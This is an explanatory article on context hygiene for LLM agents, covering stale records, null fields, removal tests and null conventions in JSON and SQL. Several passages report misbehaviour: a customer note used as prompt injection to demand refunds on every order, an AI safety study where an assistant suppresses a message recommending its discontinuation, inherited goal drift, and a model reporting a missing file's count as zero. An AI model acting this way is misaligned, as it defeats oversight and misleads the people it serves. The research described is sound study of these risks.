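# Context hygiene for LLM agents: null fields, stale data and unexplained text

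## What an agent's context contains and how it is put together

Context hygiene is the practice of keeping an AI agent's context limited to material that is current, needed, explained and of known origin. An agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model (LLM) and performing the actions the model requests, such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a refund. The context is all the text the program gives the model for one of those calls. It usually includes a lot of material that nobody chose for that call, such as blank fields in a database record, the result of an hour-old search or a rule that someone wrote for an older version of the software, and the model can act on any of it.

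### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including its own output. According to *Context windows*, a documentation page from the AI developer Anthropic, the window is 1 million tokens for the company's recent Claude models and 200,000 for the others. Accuracy and recall tend to fall as the context grows, well before the window is full, so extra text can do harm even in a large window.

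The software around the model is called the harness. In computing, the word also has an older meaning, a program that runs tests and records the scores. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) distinguishes the two by timing, since an agent harness acts during the task while a test harness measures from outside. De Macedo requires an agent harness to have a loop, an interface to tools, management of what enters and leaves the context, and controls that do not depend on the model following instructions. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the third requirement more concretely, saying that the harness determines what the model sees, where to store state, and in what form the results of actions come back.

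Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, write the loop as a short algorithm. The agent starts with a state made up of a system prompt (a standing block of instructions) and a set of tool descriptions. When the user writes something, the harness adds the message to the state and sends the whole to the model. The model returns a response *R*, which may include requests to use tools. The harness runs those tools, collects their results *E*, and adds both to the state *I*:

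*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*R*ₜ} ∪ *E*ₜ

The harness then calls the model again. When a response contains no tool request, the harness shows it to the user and waits for the next message. Compaction is the only step that makes the state smaller, and it does this by replacing older history with something shorter when space runs low. No step checks whether an item from an earlier round is still true.

The model keeps nothing between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the API as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full conversation each time. (A test feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a few minutes, which saves resending it.) The same page notes that the caller can include earlier replies that the model never wrote. The agent's apparent memory of the conversation is a transcript supplied by the harness, which can shorten it, reorder it or introduce errors.

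### Where the text comes from

Information about how agents assemble their context comes more from documentation and published code than from experiments. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives one of the fullest accounts, describing OpenAI's open-source coding agent. Before the user's first message, Codex adds the system prompt, the tool descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any instructions from a configuration file, the contents of instruction files in which users and teams keep their conventions, and a short message giving the current folder and command shell. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight it should have (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest priority to lowest). The role does not reliably show who wrote the message. For example, the instruction files and the message about the current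 folder both have the role "user", although the user typed neither into the conversation.

Codex also avoids editing what it has already sent. Model providers can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the text of the old one, so a change near the top means redoing most of that computation. If the user moves to another folder mid-session, Codex therefore deliberately keeps the outdated note about the current folder and appends a new one. The model has to infer from their order that the later note replaces the earlier one.

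Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative token counts for a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. About 7,850 tokens load before the user types anything, including 4,200 for the system prompt, 1,800 for the project's instruction file and 680 for stored memories, which are notes the model made for itself in earlier sessions. The user's request to fix a login bug adds 45. The agent then reads four files, which add 6,900 tokens, but the user's terminal shows only a one-line notice for each file. The person supervising an agent therefore normally sees only a small part of what the model receives, and is badly placed to notice when something in it is wrong.

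Three more kinds of material build up as the work goes on. Tool observations are the results of tool calls as the harness recorded them, so each shows only how things stood at the time. Summaries replace older history after compaction. Many agents also receive application state, which is data from the surrounding software, such as a customer's account or the contents of a form. The harness serialises this data, turning a structure in the computer's memory into text, usually in JSON, a notation that puts each field's name beside its value. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, sorts context by whether the model, a person, or the agent's software at fixed moments decides to load it. Leftovers get in most easily when the software decides, because nobody looks at the particular case.

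### A refund agent in three turns

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. It has two tools, one that fetches an order and one that refunds it. On Tuesday a customer asks where order 5512 is. The harness sends the system prompt, the two tool descriptions and the question; the model asks for the order; the harness fetches it and appends this record:

```json
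{"order_id": "5512", "status": "in_transit", "total": 1000,
 "delivered_at": null, "refund_id": null, "hold_code": null,
 "customer_note": "Leave with neighbour at no. 9"}
```

On the second call, the model replies that the parcel is on its way. It needed only the status field for this reply, but the other six fields also stay in the context. Three of them are null fields, which are present but hold the marker null instead of a value.

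On Thursday the customer writes that the parcel arrived with the cup broken and asks for a refund. The harness resends the whole history with the new message at the end. The shop's database now has a delivery date, but the context still has Tuesday's record, which lists the order as in transit with no delivery date. Unless the harness added a timestamp, nothing shows that the record is two days old. A model that relies on the record may refuse the refund because the parcel appears not to have arrived. Suppose the model relies on the customer's message instead and requests the refund.

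The refund tool passes on what the payment company returns. In the realistic sample record in Stripe's *The Refund object*, the amount is 1000, the status is "succeeded", the reason, the receipt number and two fields about transfer reversals are null, and a field named "metadata" holds an empty object. According to Stripe's documentation, the amount is in the smallest unit of the currency, so this refund is for $10.00, and a null in an optional field that identifies the application behind a refund does not necessarily mean there was no such application. The harness sends the record without the documentation, so a model could take the amount for dollars and tell the customer that $1,000 was coming.

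On the third turn the customer asks whether the refund went through and whether there is a receipt. The model now has the order record, whose refund field is null, and the refund record, whose status is "succeeded". The model has received the order record in four of five calls, and the record has been wrong since the parcel arrived. The receipt number is null, which might mean that no receipt exists, that one will follow, or that the shop sends its own, and nothing in the context shows which.

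The model gets the facts about an order only through its context. It won't receive the current delivery date from the database until the harness fetches the order again. If the harness had dropped the refund record and the messages about it to save space, nothing in the context would show that the model had already paid the refund, and it might pay it again.

### Unused variables and unused fields

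The hold code would not affect a conventional refund program. The program copies only the fields specified in its code, such as the total and the currency, into the payment request. Its output would be identical whether the hold code was null, blank or filled with unrelated text. Similarly, a programmer can leave an unused variable in a program for years without causing problems, because no instruction refers to it.

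A model has no such list of fields. The harness turns the whole record into text, the text becomes tokens, and all the tokens go into the computation that produces the reply. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* explains that LLMs use the transformer design, in which every token can attend to every other, so *n* tokens give *n*² pairwise relationships. Doubling the context quadruples the pairs. The hold code's name and its null enter this computation in the same way as the customer's complaint.

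A stray field doesn't always change the answer. Models learn to give irrelevant text little weight, and *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025) notes that large models, especially those trained to reason at length, are getting better at it. It also reports a test in which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, failed to handle a query when given descriptions of all 46 tools but succeeded with 19, although the longer list fitted easily in its context window. That model is weak by current standards, so the result is limited evidence of what a strong one would do. But it does illustrate the difference from the variable, since the model has to succeed in ignoring the extra field every time, whereas the program cannot use it.

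Tool results often lose potentially useful information before they reach the model. Many tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets a server return structured data with a formal description of its fields. *Structured Content vs Content* examined the code of 22 popular servers and found that 8 sent their results only as JSON text, without such a description, and 10 only as rendered text such as prose or Markdown. With rendered text, the server's code determines whether an empty field disappears, leaves a gap or becomes a word.

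### How hygiene differs from prompt writing and context engineering

Prompt writing, or prompt engineering, means wording instructions so that a model does what the writer wants. The shop could have an excellent system prompt and still send the model Tuesday's record on Thursday. Context engineering is much broader. Anthropic uses the term for all the strategies for choosing and maintaining the tokens a model receives, including designing tools, choosing examples, searching for useful documents and dividing work among several agents. Thoughtworks describes it as "curating what the model sees so that you get a better result".

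Context hygiene is the part of context engineering that deals with material that should be removed from the context or changed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system that aims to give the model everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Hygiene deals with the irrelevant and misleading material. Some practitioners already use the term. *Context Hygiene*, a published set of personal notes, uses it for managing and pruning context throughout its life, and Microsoft's *Instructions Hygiene* (2026) applies the idea to the instruction files of coding agents.

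Context hygiene sometimes means adding text, such as a date beside the order record or a line stating that amounts are in cents. Shorter context is not always better. According to Microsoft's article, a 30-line instruction file with wrong commands is worse than a 100-line file of necessary facts.

### Four faults

An item in the context can be unexplained, out of date, unneeded or untrusted. These terms describe the item itself, not how the model handles it, since a model may well work correctly despite a faulty item.

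Material is unexplained when the context doesn't state what it means, why it is there or whether it still applies. The blank hold code is the clearest example, but a field with a value can be unexplained too. The 1000 in the refund record is a valid value, but it is unexplained as long as its unit appears only in Stripe's documentation.

Tuesday's record is out of date by Thursday because it no longer matches the database. Instructions also go out of date. Microsoft's article describes teams that add a workaround to an instruction file when a tool breaks and leave it there after the tool is repaired, so agents keep avoiding a problem that no longer exists.

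Unneeded material may be true and clear but irrelevant to the task. What the agent needs changes as the work proceeds, so the note about the neighbour becomes unneeded once the parcel has arrived. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on a framework for personal agents, observes that a tool result that was critical three steps ago may be noise now, while a constraint from the start of the session still applies. Age alone is therefore a bad test of whether material is needed. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of coding agents, describes AgentDiet, a system that removes useless, redundant and expired information from an agent's history as it works, which addresses both this fault and the previous one. The survey adds that such removal can discard evidence the agent needs later.

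The remaining fault is untrusted material, which is material whose origin nobody has established or that someone outside the operator's control could have written. *ElephantBroker* (2026) argues that an agent will give less reliable answers, however capable its model, if it fills its context with unverified claims and leaves out facts that its tools have verified. Untrusted material can also carry an attack known as prompt injection. For example, the customer's note is free text, so a customer could use it to tell the agent to refund every order on the account.

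One item can have several faults, and fixing one may leave the others. If the harness fetches order 5512 again on Thursday, the delivery date will be right, but the hold code will still be null with no explanation of what a hold is, and the note will still be whatever the customer typed.

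## Why a model may act on text that nobody explained

Unlike a conventional refund program, a model can react to the unexplained hold code in the order record. The case for expecting it to do so, at least some of the time, has three premises:

1. Every token in the context can affect the output.
2. Models learn from text and tasks in which the supplied details usually matter.
3. A leftover carries no mark that sets it apart from material someone chose.

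A model may therefore treat leftover text as relevant. Only experiments can show how often this happens, because it depends on the model, the text and the task. Most of the available experiments use unrelated sentences, random documents or other agents' histories, so their results apply to null fields only by analogy.

### Unrelated text changes the computation

Models of this kind can use earlier tokens when processing each token, but they could in principle learn to give unrelated ones almost no weight. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of five small open models to see whether they do this. In their running example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". They measured the model's logit for "Berlin" (the raw score that it converts into a probability), then placed other text before the sentence and measured again.

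| Text placed in front | Change in the score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much damage as a false statement about Germany, even though the attention heads that look for possible answers gave it little attention. An attention head is a component that reads from some positions in the text and writes to others. Much of the damage came from a small group of other heads, which shifted part of their attention from the question to the added sentence. They then contributed less support for "Berlin", mainly because they drew less from the question. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly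 1% of the total, from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks.

So irrelevant text can do harm even when a model doesn't use it as evidence. These models are weak by current standards, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the effect may not be the same size in strong ones.

### Supplied details usually matter

People generally mention things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made relevance one of the maxims of cooperative conversation. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that anything a speaker deliberately communicates comes with a presumption that it is worth the listener's effort to process. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) sets out both principles. If a shop assistant tells a colleague that the hold code on an order is blank, the colleague will assume that this matters. Models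 learn from text by people who mostly follow this convention, so a model that predicts such text well has probably also learned to expect that what is mentioned is relevant.

Shi, Chen and colleagues observed in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) that most benchmarks of the time, like exam problems, supplied only information relevant to the solution.

Using all the supplied text often helps, too. In *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), a small Llama model continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia's main language was added before the prompt, the model's top answers included "Spanish". The added sentence shows that the name of a language should come next, even though it contains no fact about Argentina. A model that ignored all text about other countries would have done worse.

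If the habit comes from training, different training should weaken it. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on school mathematics problems with strong distractors made models more robust, including on problems unlike those in the training set. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, for picking out the helpful information amid noise, and its average score on tasks with an unrelated chat in the context rose from 34.8 to 40.8. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples instead lowered the score to 21.7. Both experiments show that training affects how a model handles irrelevant text, but neither shows that the original habit came from the conventions of human conversation.

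### Leftovers look like everything else

In the refund agent's context, the hold code is in the same record as the order's status and uses the same notation. An experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests why that resemblance matters. They took 100 school mathematics problems that models of the time could solve and added one irrelevant sentence to each, in many variations. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When they added a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96.

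With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 95% on the original problems to 72% with the added sentence. The model solved only 6 of the 100 problems consistently across all the sentences the researchers added. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic (63%, against 81% for another topic) and when it mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem (68%, against 77% when it didn't). Leftover text in an agent's context usually has both features, since it comes from the same customer's records and concerns the same order.

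In that study, telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72% to 78%, so an explicit mark helped somewhat. The models tested are now outdated, and a current model can often infer from a date or a later message that a record is old. The premise that leftovers carry no mark is therefore weakest where the surrounding text contains such clues, but a null hold code provides none.

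### The removal test

To find out whether a particular item influences an agent, a tester can take it out and check whether the agent behaves differently. Let *c* be the full context, *x* the item, *c* ∖ *x* the same context without it, and *a* the agent's action. The item matters if

*P*(*a* | *c*) ≠ *P*(*a* | *c* ∖ *x*)

while the model, its settings, its tools and the rest of the text stay fixed. The comparison is between distributions because models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same context can lead to a refund in one run and a question in the next. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue for this reason that a single run cannot show what caused a decision, and that researchers should resample many times. They also found that a hint can affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. Reading the agent's explanation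 is therefore no substitute for the test.

Shared wording isn't reliable evidence that a model used a document, because the document and the answer may resemble each other only because both concern the same question. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) instead removes the document and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate anything new, but it measures the document's effect only on the answer the model gave.

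With agents, the test works best at a single decision. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps the history up to that decision fixed, edits only what the model can see, and compares samples from the two versions. Rerunning the whole task takes more computation, and the runs may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. *StateWise* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent's stored records, removing or changing one at a time in a temporary copy of the context. A tester also needs to know how much the results vary without any edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) measures this by resampling a decision from the unchanged agent.

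It can be hard to test the effect of one piece of text while keeping everything else fixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), agents stuck closely to a table of earlier results until the researchers removed it. But the researchers had also removed the tool settings for including and excluding those results, so they couldn't tell which change had made the difference. They had to run another experiment covering all four combinations, with and without the table and with and without the settings.

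### An invented example with 200 runs per condition

Suppose the shop's rules require a photo of the damage before any refund. A tester rebuilds Thursday's context, connects the agent to a simulated payment tool, and counts the runs in which the agent pays a refund without asking for a photo. All the numbers here are invented.

| Condition | Harmful runs out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hold code absent | 8 | 4% |
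| Hold code null, no explanation | 22 | 11% |
| Hold code null, with explanation | 10 | 5% |

Adding the null field raises the rate by 7 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 200 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 200) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 12 points. Zero lies outside the interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be small or large. With a quarter as many runs, the same rates would give an interval of about −3 to 17, and the tester could not rule out that the field did nothing.

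This comparison doesn't show why the field matters. The model may take the null to mean that the order has passed every check. Or the word "hold" may draw attention away from the rule about photos, whatever the field's value. The explained condition helps to separate these possibilities. In it, the harness keeps the field and adds a note saying that the warehouse sets this code when stock is short, that null means there is no shortage, and that the field has no bearing on refunds. In the example, the rate then falls to 5%, 6 points below the rate with the unexplained null (interval about 1 to 11) and 1 point above the rate with no field (interval about −3 to 5).

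Removing the field tests whether its presence changes what the agent does, while explaining the field and leaving it in place tests whether knowing the meaning changes what the agent does. If the rate had stayed at 11% with the note, the missing meaning would not have been the problem, and the shop would do better to drop the field. But the agent may need the hold code for a different job, such as telling customers why a parcel is late. Removing the code would then fix one error but cause another, and the shop would need an explanation that works.

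The note adds new text, and its remark about refunds could make the model more careful whatever it explains. A good test would therefore include a condition with a note of the same length about another field. Anyone who runs this test on 40 harmless fields should also expect about two to pass the 95% threshold by chance.

### Limits of removal

In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) redraws a step in an agent's run rather than removing it, arguing that removal puts the system in a situation it would never normally encounter. This objection is strong against deleting a whole tool result, which leaves a request unanswered, but weaker against deleting an optional field, since records without one are common.

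Mahale also shows how a test can mislead when later steps involve chance. He constructs a chain of four steps: two that don't affect the outcome, a retrieval, and a tool call that follows the retrieved value 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If a tester redraws one step, reruns the later ones and compares the average result with the single original run, one of the irrelevant steps appears to have exactly as much effect as the retrieval. Comparing two batches of fresh runs, as in the refund example, avoids this error because the same chance variation affects both batches.

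Reusing the original random numbers also removes the false effect, but in about one run in ten, the retrieval's direct effect on the outcome and its effect through the tool call cancel exactly. The decisive step then scores zero, so a zero in one run doesn't prove that a step did nothing. Testing only the next action can also miss effects, because a leftover may barely change that action and still lead the agent to look up something different, with consequences several steps later.

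### Do capable models ignore irrelevant text?

One objection to the whole argument is that models have improved greatly since 2023 and may have learned to disregard what they don't need. Newer evidence partly supports this.

NoisyBench, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, takes eleven datasets and adds a random document, an unrelated chat, or a distractor written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, averaged 77.8 on the clean tasks, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with the distractor. On retail customer service tasks, its score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 when the context included an unrelated chat. Giving models tools and a multi-step workflow improved results on clean tasks but worsened them on noisy ones. The researchers attribute this to agents trusting tool outputs too readily and carrying early mistakes into later steps.

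The benchmark's largest drop, 80.6% for a small DeepSeek model, partly reflects how the scores are averaged. The benchmark uses a harmonic mean, which one very low score can drag down, and this model scored 0.8 on the retail tasks. A plain average of the same eleven scores still falls a lot, by about 45%, from 48 to 27.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested newer models by placing about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before the question. They ran each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it, and found that the text made some questions harder and others easier. Because these changes largely cancelled in the total, GPT-5.5's overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, which looks like the robustness that the objection predicts.

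They measured this with two quantities. Instability is the average size of the change per question, in either direction. Worst-tail degradation is the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls. Sampling produces some apparent change even when the text has no effect, so they estimated that amount from the runs without added text and subtracted it. GPT-5.5's instability was between 1.4 and 4.9 points, and its worst-tail degradation was between 4.3 and 12.2. Mistral Large 3's worst-tail degradation reached 53.2.

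The affected questions differed from model to model, with almost no correlation. A model was somewhat more likely to change its answer when it was already unsure, but its uncertainty didn't predict the direction of the change. A developer therefore can't list the dangerous cases in advance or reuse a list made for another model. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the instability but did not remove it. Irrelevant text may also shorten the reasoning itself, as *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports for passages of Shakespeare placed before a problem.

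The strongest support for the objection comes from real agent runs. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark text in agents' histories that looked removable, such as restatements of a plan or unnecessary politeness. They then deleted the marked text from the earlier reasoning of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, and sampled its next action 16 times with the deletion and 16 times without. For comparison, they also tried deleting all the earlier reasoning.

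| Tasks | Turns changed, marked text deleted | Turns changed, all reasoning deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| General tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 10.5% | 37.9% |

The significance threshold was 5%, so about 5% of turns would count as changed even if the deletion did nothing. The 3.0% for software repair therefore does not indicate an effect in individual turns. Pooled over all turns, the shift was detectable, but it was only 1.8% as large as the ordinary variation between runs. The agents also solved as many software tasks after the deletion as before. In general tool use, however, deleting marked text after the first turn cut the share of solved tasks from 75.3% to 65.6%, with nine tasks newly failed and none newly solved.

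These results conflict less than they seem to. The text that Zeng and colleagues deleted mostly repeated other parts of the context, and a model loses little by ignoring repetition. Made-up words are also easy to recognise as junk. The most harmful material in NoisyBench resembled the question, much as an old order record or a blank field in the right customer's file resembles the task. Capable models do ignore much irrelevant material, but a model can have a good average score even if one field changes the outcome for a few customers.

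### Continuing another agent's history

Some leftovers are records of what an agent did before. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether a model would carry on with another model's mistakes. Their agents manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders press them to favour environmental shares instead. The researchers measure how far the agent has drifted from its goal as

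drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in shares that fit the goal − money in shares that don't) / total budget

which is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when none does.

All the newer models showed almost no drift when they worked alone for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took the history of one run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift. Models that reason at length before acting resisted it better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

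In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, and for ten more after it should have returned to profit. Of the models that then took over, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the environmental shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. The result is harder to interpret because the newer models inherited the portfolio as well as the text. A strict removal test would have kept the portfolio and deleted only the history.

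Another of their experiments is closer to the case of leftover text that nobody has marked as outdated. A model worked towards profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to demand lower emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. The history was now full of the model's own actions towards a goal that no longer applied. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude with reasoning turned on adapted well.

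The effect also depends on the setting. Most models recovered from an inherited history in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to order a queue of patients. The researchers suggest this may be because the task was simpler. A model's tendency to follow system instructions over a user's conflicting ones predicted little about whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B did fairly well on a direct test of this tendency and still drifted.

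Outside such simulations, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how text left by some agents influenced the goals and reasoning of others.

### The UK study of incidental features

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, produced the largest experiment on how surroundings affect agents. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that go against norms or human intentions. In one of their 11 simulated environments, an assistant picks out workplace messages for a chief executive, and the unsanctioned action is to suppress a message recommending the assistant's discontinuation.

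The researchers varied 12 features of the environment independently and at random, and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. Six were strategic features, such as a threat to replace the agent, which changed what an agent with goals of its own would gain from misbehaving. The other six included instructions, the date of the scenario and "filler richness", which means the presence of substantial content irrelevant to the task. Varying the features independently let the researchers estimate the effect of each one separately, which amounts to a removal test on a very large scale.

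Effects are reported as odds ratios instead of differences in percentage points. In the invented refund example, a rise from 4% to 11% multiplies the odds of a harmful action by about 3, while a rise from 50% to 57% multiplies them by only 1.3, although both are increases of 7 points. For rare actions, the odds ratio gives a better idea of how much has changed.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained roughly equal shares of the variation in behaviour. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a plain summary of the study, reports that the two most influential strategic features each changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of about 1.5. It also acknowledges that the even split depends on which features the researchers chose.

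Filler, or irrelevant content, is the tested feature most like leftover text, and its effect varied by developer. Anthropic's models misbehaved more often when the environment contained more of it, and Meta's less often. Google's showed almost no effect, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. The size of these effects in ordinary use is uncertain, because the researchers had adjusted the environments until unsanctioned behaviour appeared, and some models wrote that they might be in a test. But since the direction of the effect differed, developers have good reason to repeat a removal test when they change models. A field that was harmless with the old model may cause problems with the new one.

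## What null, blank and missing fields can mean

A null field is shorter than any of the distractors in these experiments, and it may not be a distractor, because a blank can be information the agent needs, such as that a parcel has not arrived. But JSON's null marks the absence of a value without giving the reason. On Tuesday, order 5512 had a null delivery date because the parcel was still in transit. The same null could have had at least six other causes, and most of them call for a different response to a customer who asks whether the parcel has arrived.

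| Meaning of the null | How it came about | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be none | The parcel is still in transit | Tell the customer it is on its way |
| Not applicable | The order is a gift card sent by email | Explain that there is no parcel |
| Unknown | The courier delivered the parcel but never recorded when | Ask the customer to look for it |
| Not yet fetched | The shop requests the date only when someone opens the tracking page | Fetch the date |
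| Withheld | The courier shows the date only to the recipient | Send the customer to the courier's website |
| Failed to load | The courier's server timed out | Try again |
| No longer used | The shop moved delivery dates to another field last year | Read the other field |

The software that writes the null often has access to the reason for it. For example, a timeout raises an error that the shop's code can catch. If the code then just leaves the field null, the error never reaches the model.

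### Null, missing, empty, zero and false

Suppose the shop uses a field named "approval_limit" to store the largest refund the agent may pay without a manager's consent. A limit of 0 means a manager must approve every refund. An empty string often comes from a form that someone saved with the box blank. The value false is the wrong type for an amount, but a programmer may have used it to mean no limit applies. If the field is missing, the record may be older than the field, or the harness may have removed it.

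An empty list belongs in a field that can hold several values, such as the managers who can approve a large refund, and normally means there are none. It can also come from a search that went wrong, which is why *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of APIs that fail without an error, warns against taking an empty result from a filtered query as evidence that nothing matches.

Confusing these cases causes different errors. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for turning documents into structured data, separates fields that have a value, fields that are explicitly null and fields that are missing from the output. If the model leaves out a value that the document gives, it makes an omission, which loses true information. If it supplies a value where the correct entry is null, it makes a hallucination, which can pass false information to later steps.

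An agent can report missing data as zero. In one case from *TrustDABench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis, Qwen3.6-27B had to count the people who appeared in both of two personnel lists, but the second file wasn't there. The model detected this, wrote code that printed a count of zero if the file was missing, and answered "0". It should have named the missing file and declined to give a count.

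A blank can also mean "the same as the entry beside it". *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) describes a robotaxi fare table with a blank in the rest-day column for 17:00 to 20:00. Under the company's rules, the blank meant that the weekday fare of 7 yuan applied. Language models worked this out from the rest of the table, while systems that translated the question into a database query did not. Filling a gap by guessing can therefore be useful, but a model can't tell from the blank alone whether it is safe.

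### Conflicting conventions in ordinary software

Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed. E. F. Codd, who devised the relational model behind most business databases, introduced null to represent both missing and inapplicable information. He later proposed replacing it with two markers, one for a value that exists but hasn't been recorded, such as an employee's date of birth, and one for a value that cannot exist, such as the sales commission of someone who doesn't sell anything. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, kept a single null.

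SQL handles null with three truth values: true, false and unknown. Comparing anything with null gives unknown. "False and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true, because the unknown part can't change either result, but "true and unknown" is unknown. A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so if a manager lists everyone whose approval limit is at least $480, an employee with a null limit won't appear. Nor will that employee appear in a list of people whose limit is below $480.

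A database check on stored data treats null the opposite way from a query. A check that each refund is no larger than the approval limit rejects a refund only when the comparison is false. If the limit is null, the comparison is unknown and the refund passes. A query for employees who may pay $480 would leave out someone with a null limit, even though the check would accept a $480 refund from that person.

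Programming languages also treat null differently. JavaScript converts null to zero when it evaluates `480 <= null`, so the result is false. In Python, the same comparison with None, its equivalent of null, raises an error.

In some formats null is a command. Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*, define a standard way to send partial updates to a record. The sender lists only the changes, and the receiver goes through them field by field:

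1. If the patch gives a field an ordinary value, the receiver adds the field or replaces its old value.
2. If the patch gives a field the value null, the receiver deletes the field.
3. If the patch doesn't mention a field, the receiver leaves it alone.

Applying the patch {"approval_limit": null} to the record {"approval_limit": 500, "currency": "USD"} leaves only {"currency": "USD"}. A sender can't use this format to set a field to null, so Hoffman and Snell recommend it for records that don't use explicit nulls.

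A null caused by a failed read can lead to lost data. Suppose an agent fetches a staff record to correct a phone number, and the approval limit comes back null because part of the database timed out. If the agent changes the phone number and sends the whole record back as a merge patch, the receiver will delete the existing $500 limit, because null in a merge patch means "delete this field".

Pan's *Tool Output Schema Design* proposes a convention for agents' tools in which a missing field means "not applicable" and a null field means "applicable but unknown", much like Codd's two markers. Any documented convention is better than none, but this one conflicts with merge patches, where a missing field means "no change". A model that works with several tools may encounter both conventions in one session.

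### How nulls reach the context

Many nulls appear because software serialises whole objects by default. Pydantic, a popular Python library for describing records, writes an empty optional field as null unless the programmer excludes such fields. A customer record with 60 optional fields, only 4 of them filled in, would add 56 nulls to the context.

Agent frameworks can add null fields that were not in the original tool result. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, followed 18 specially designed tool results through four frameworks to see which distinctions survived. The strictest tests covered rich content such as images and links to files. OpenAI's framework failed these tests in 21 places, 18 of them only because it had added optional fields with null values. The extra nulls remained in the request to the model's provider. In a different test,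 the framework gave application code a null where the original result had no such field. Google's framework passed all the main tests.

Patodiya measured how the frameworks changed the data, but not how models reacted, and notes that the added nulls are harmless to a reader that treats null and missing as the same. The same data can therefore pass or fail depending on what reads it, and a framework's developer can't know how a model will read it.

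Templates are another source. A harness might fill in the line "Approval limit: {limit}" when it builds a prompt. If there is no value, Python writes "None", JavaScript writes "null" or "undefined", and the template language Jinja by default leaves a blank after the label. The same missing database value can produce any of these.

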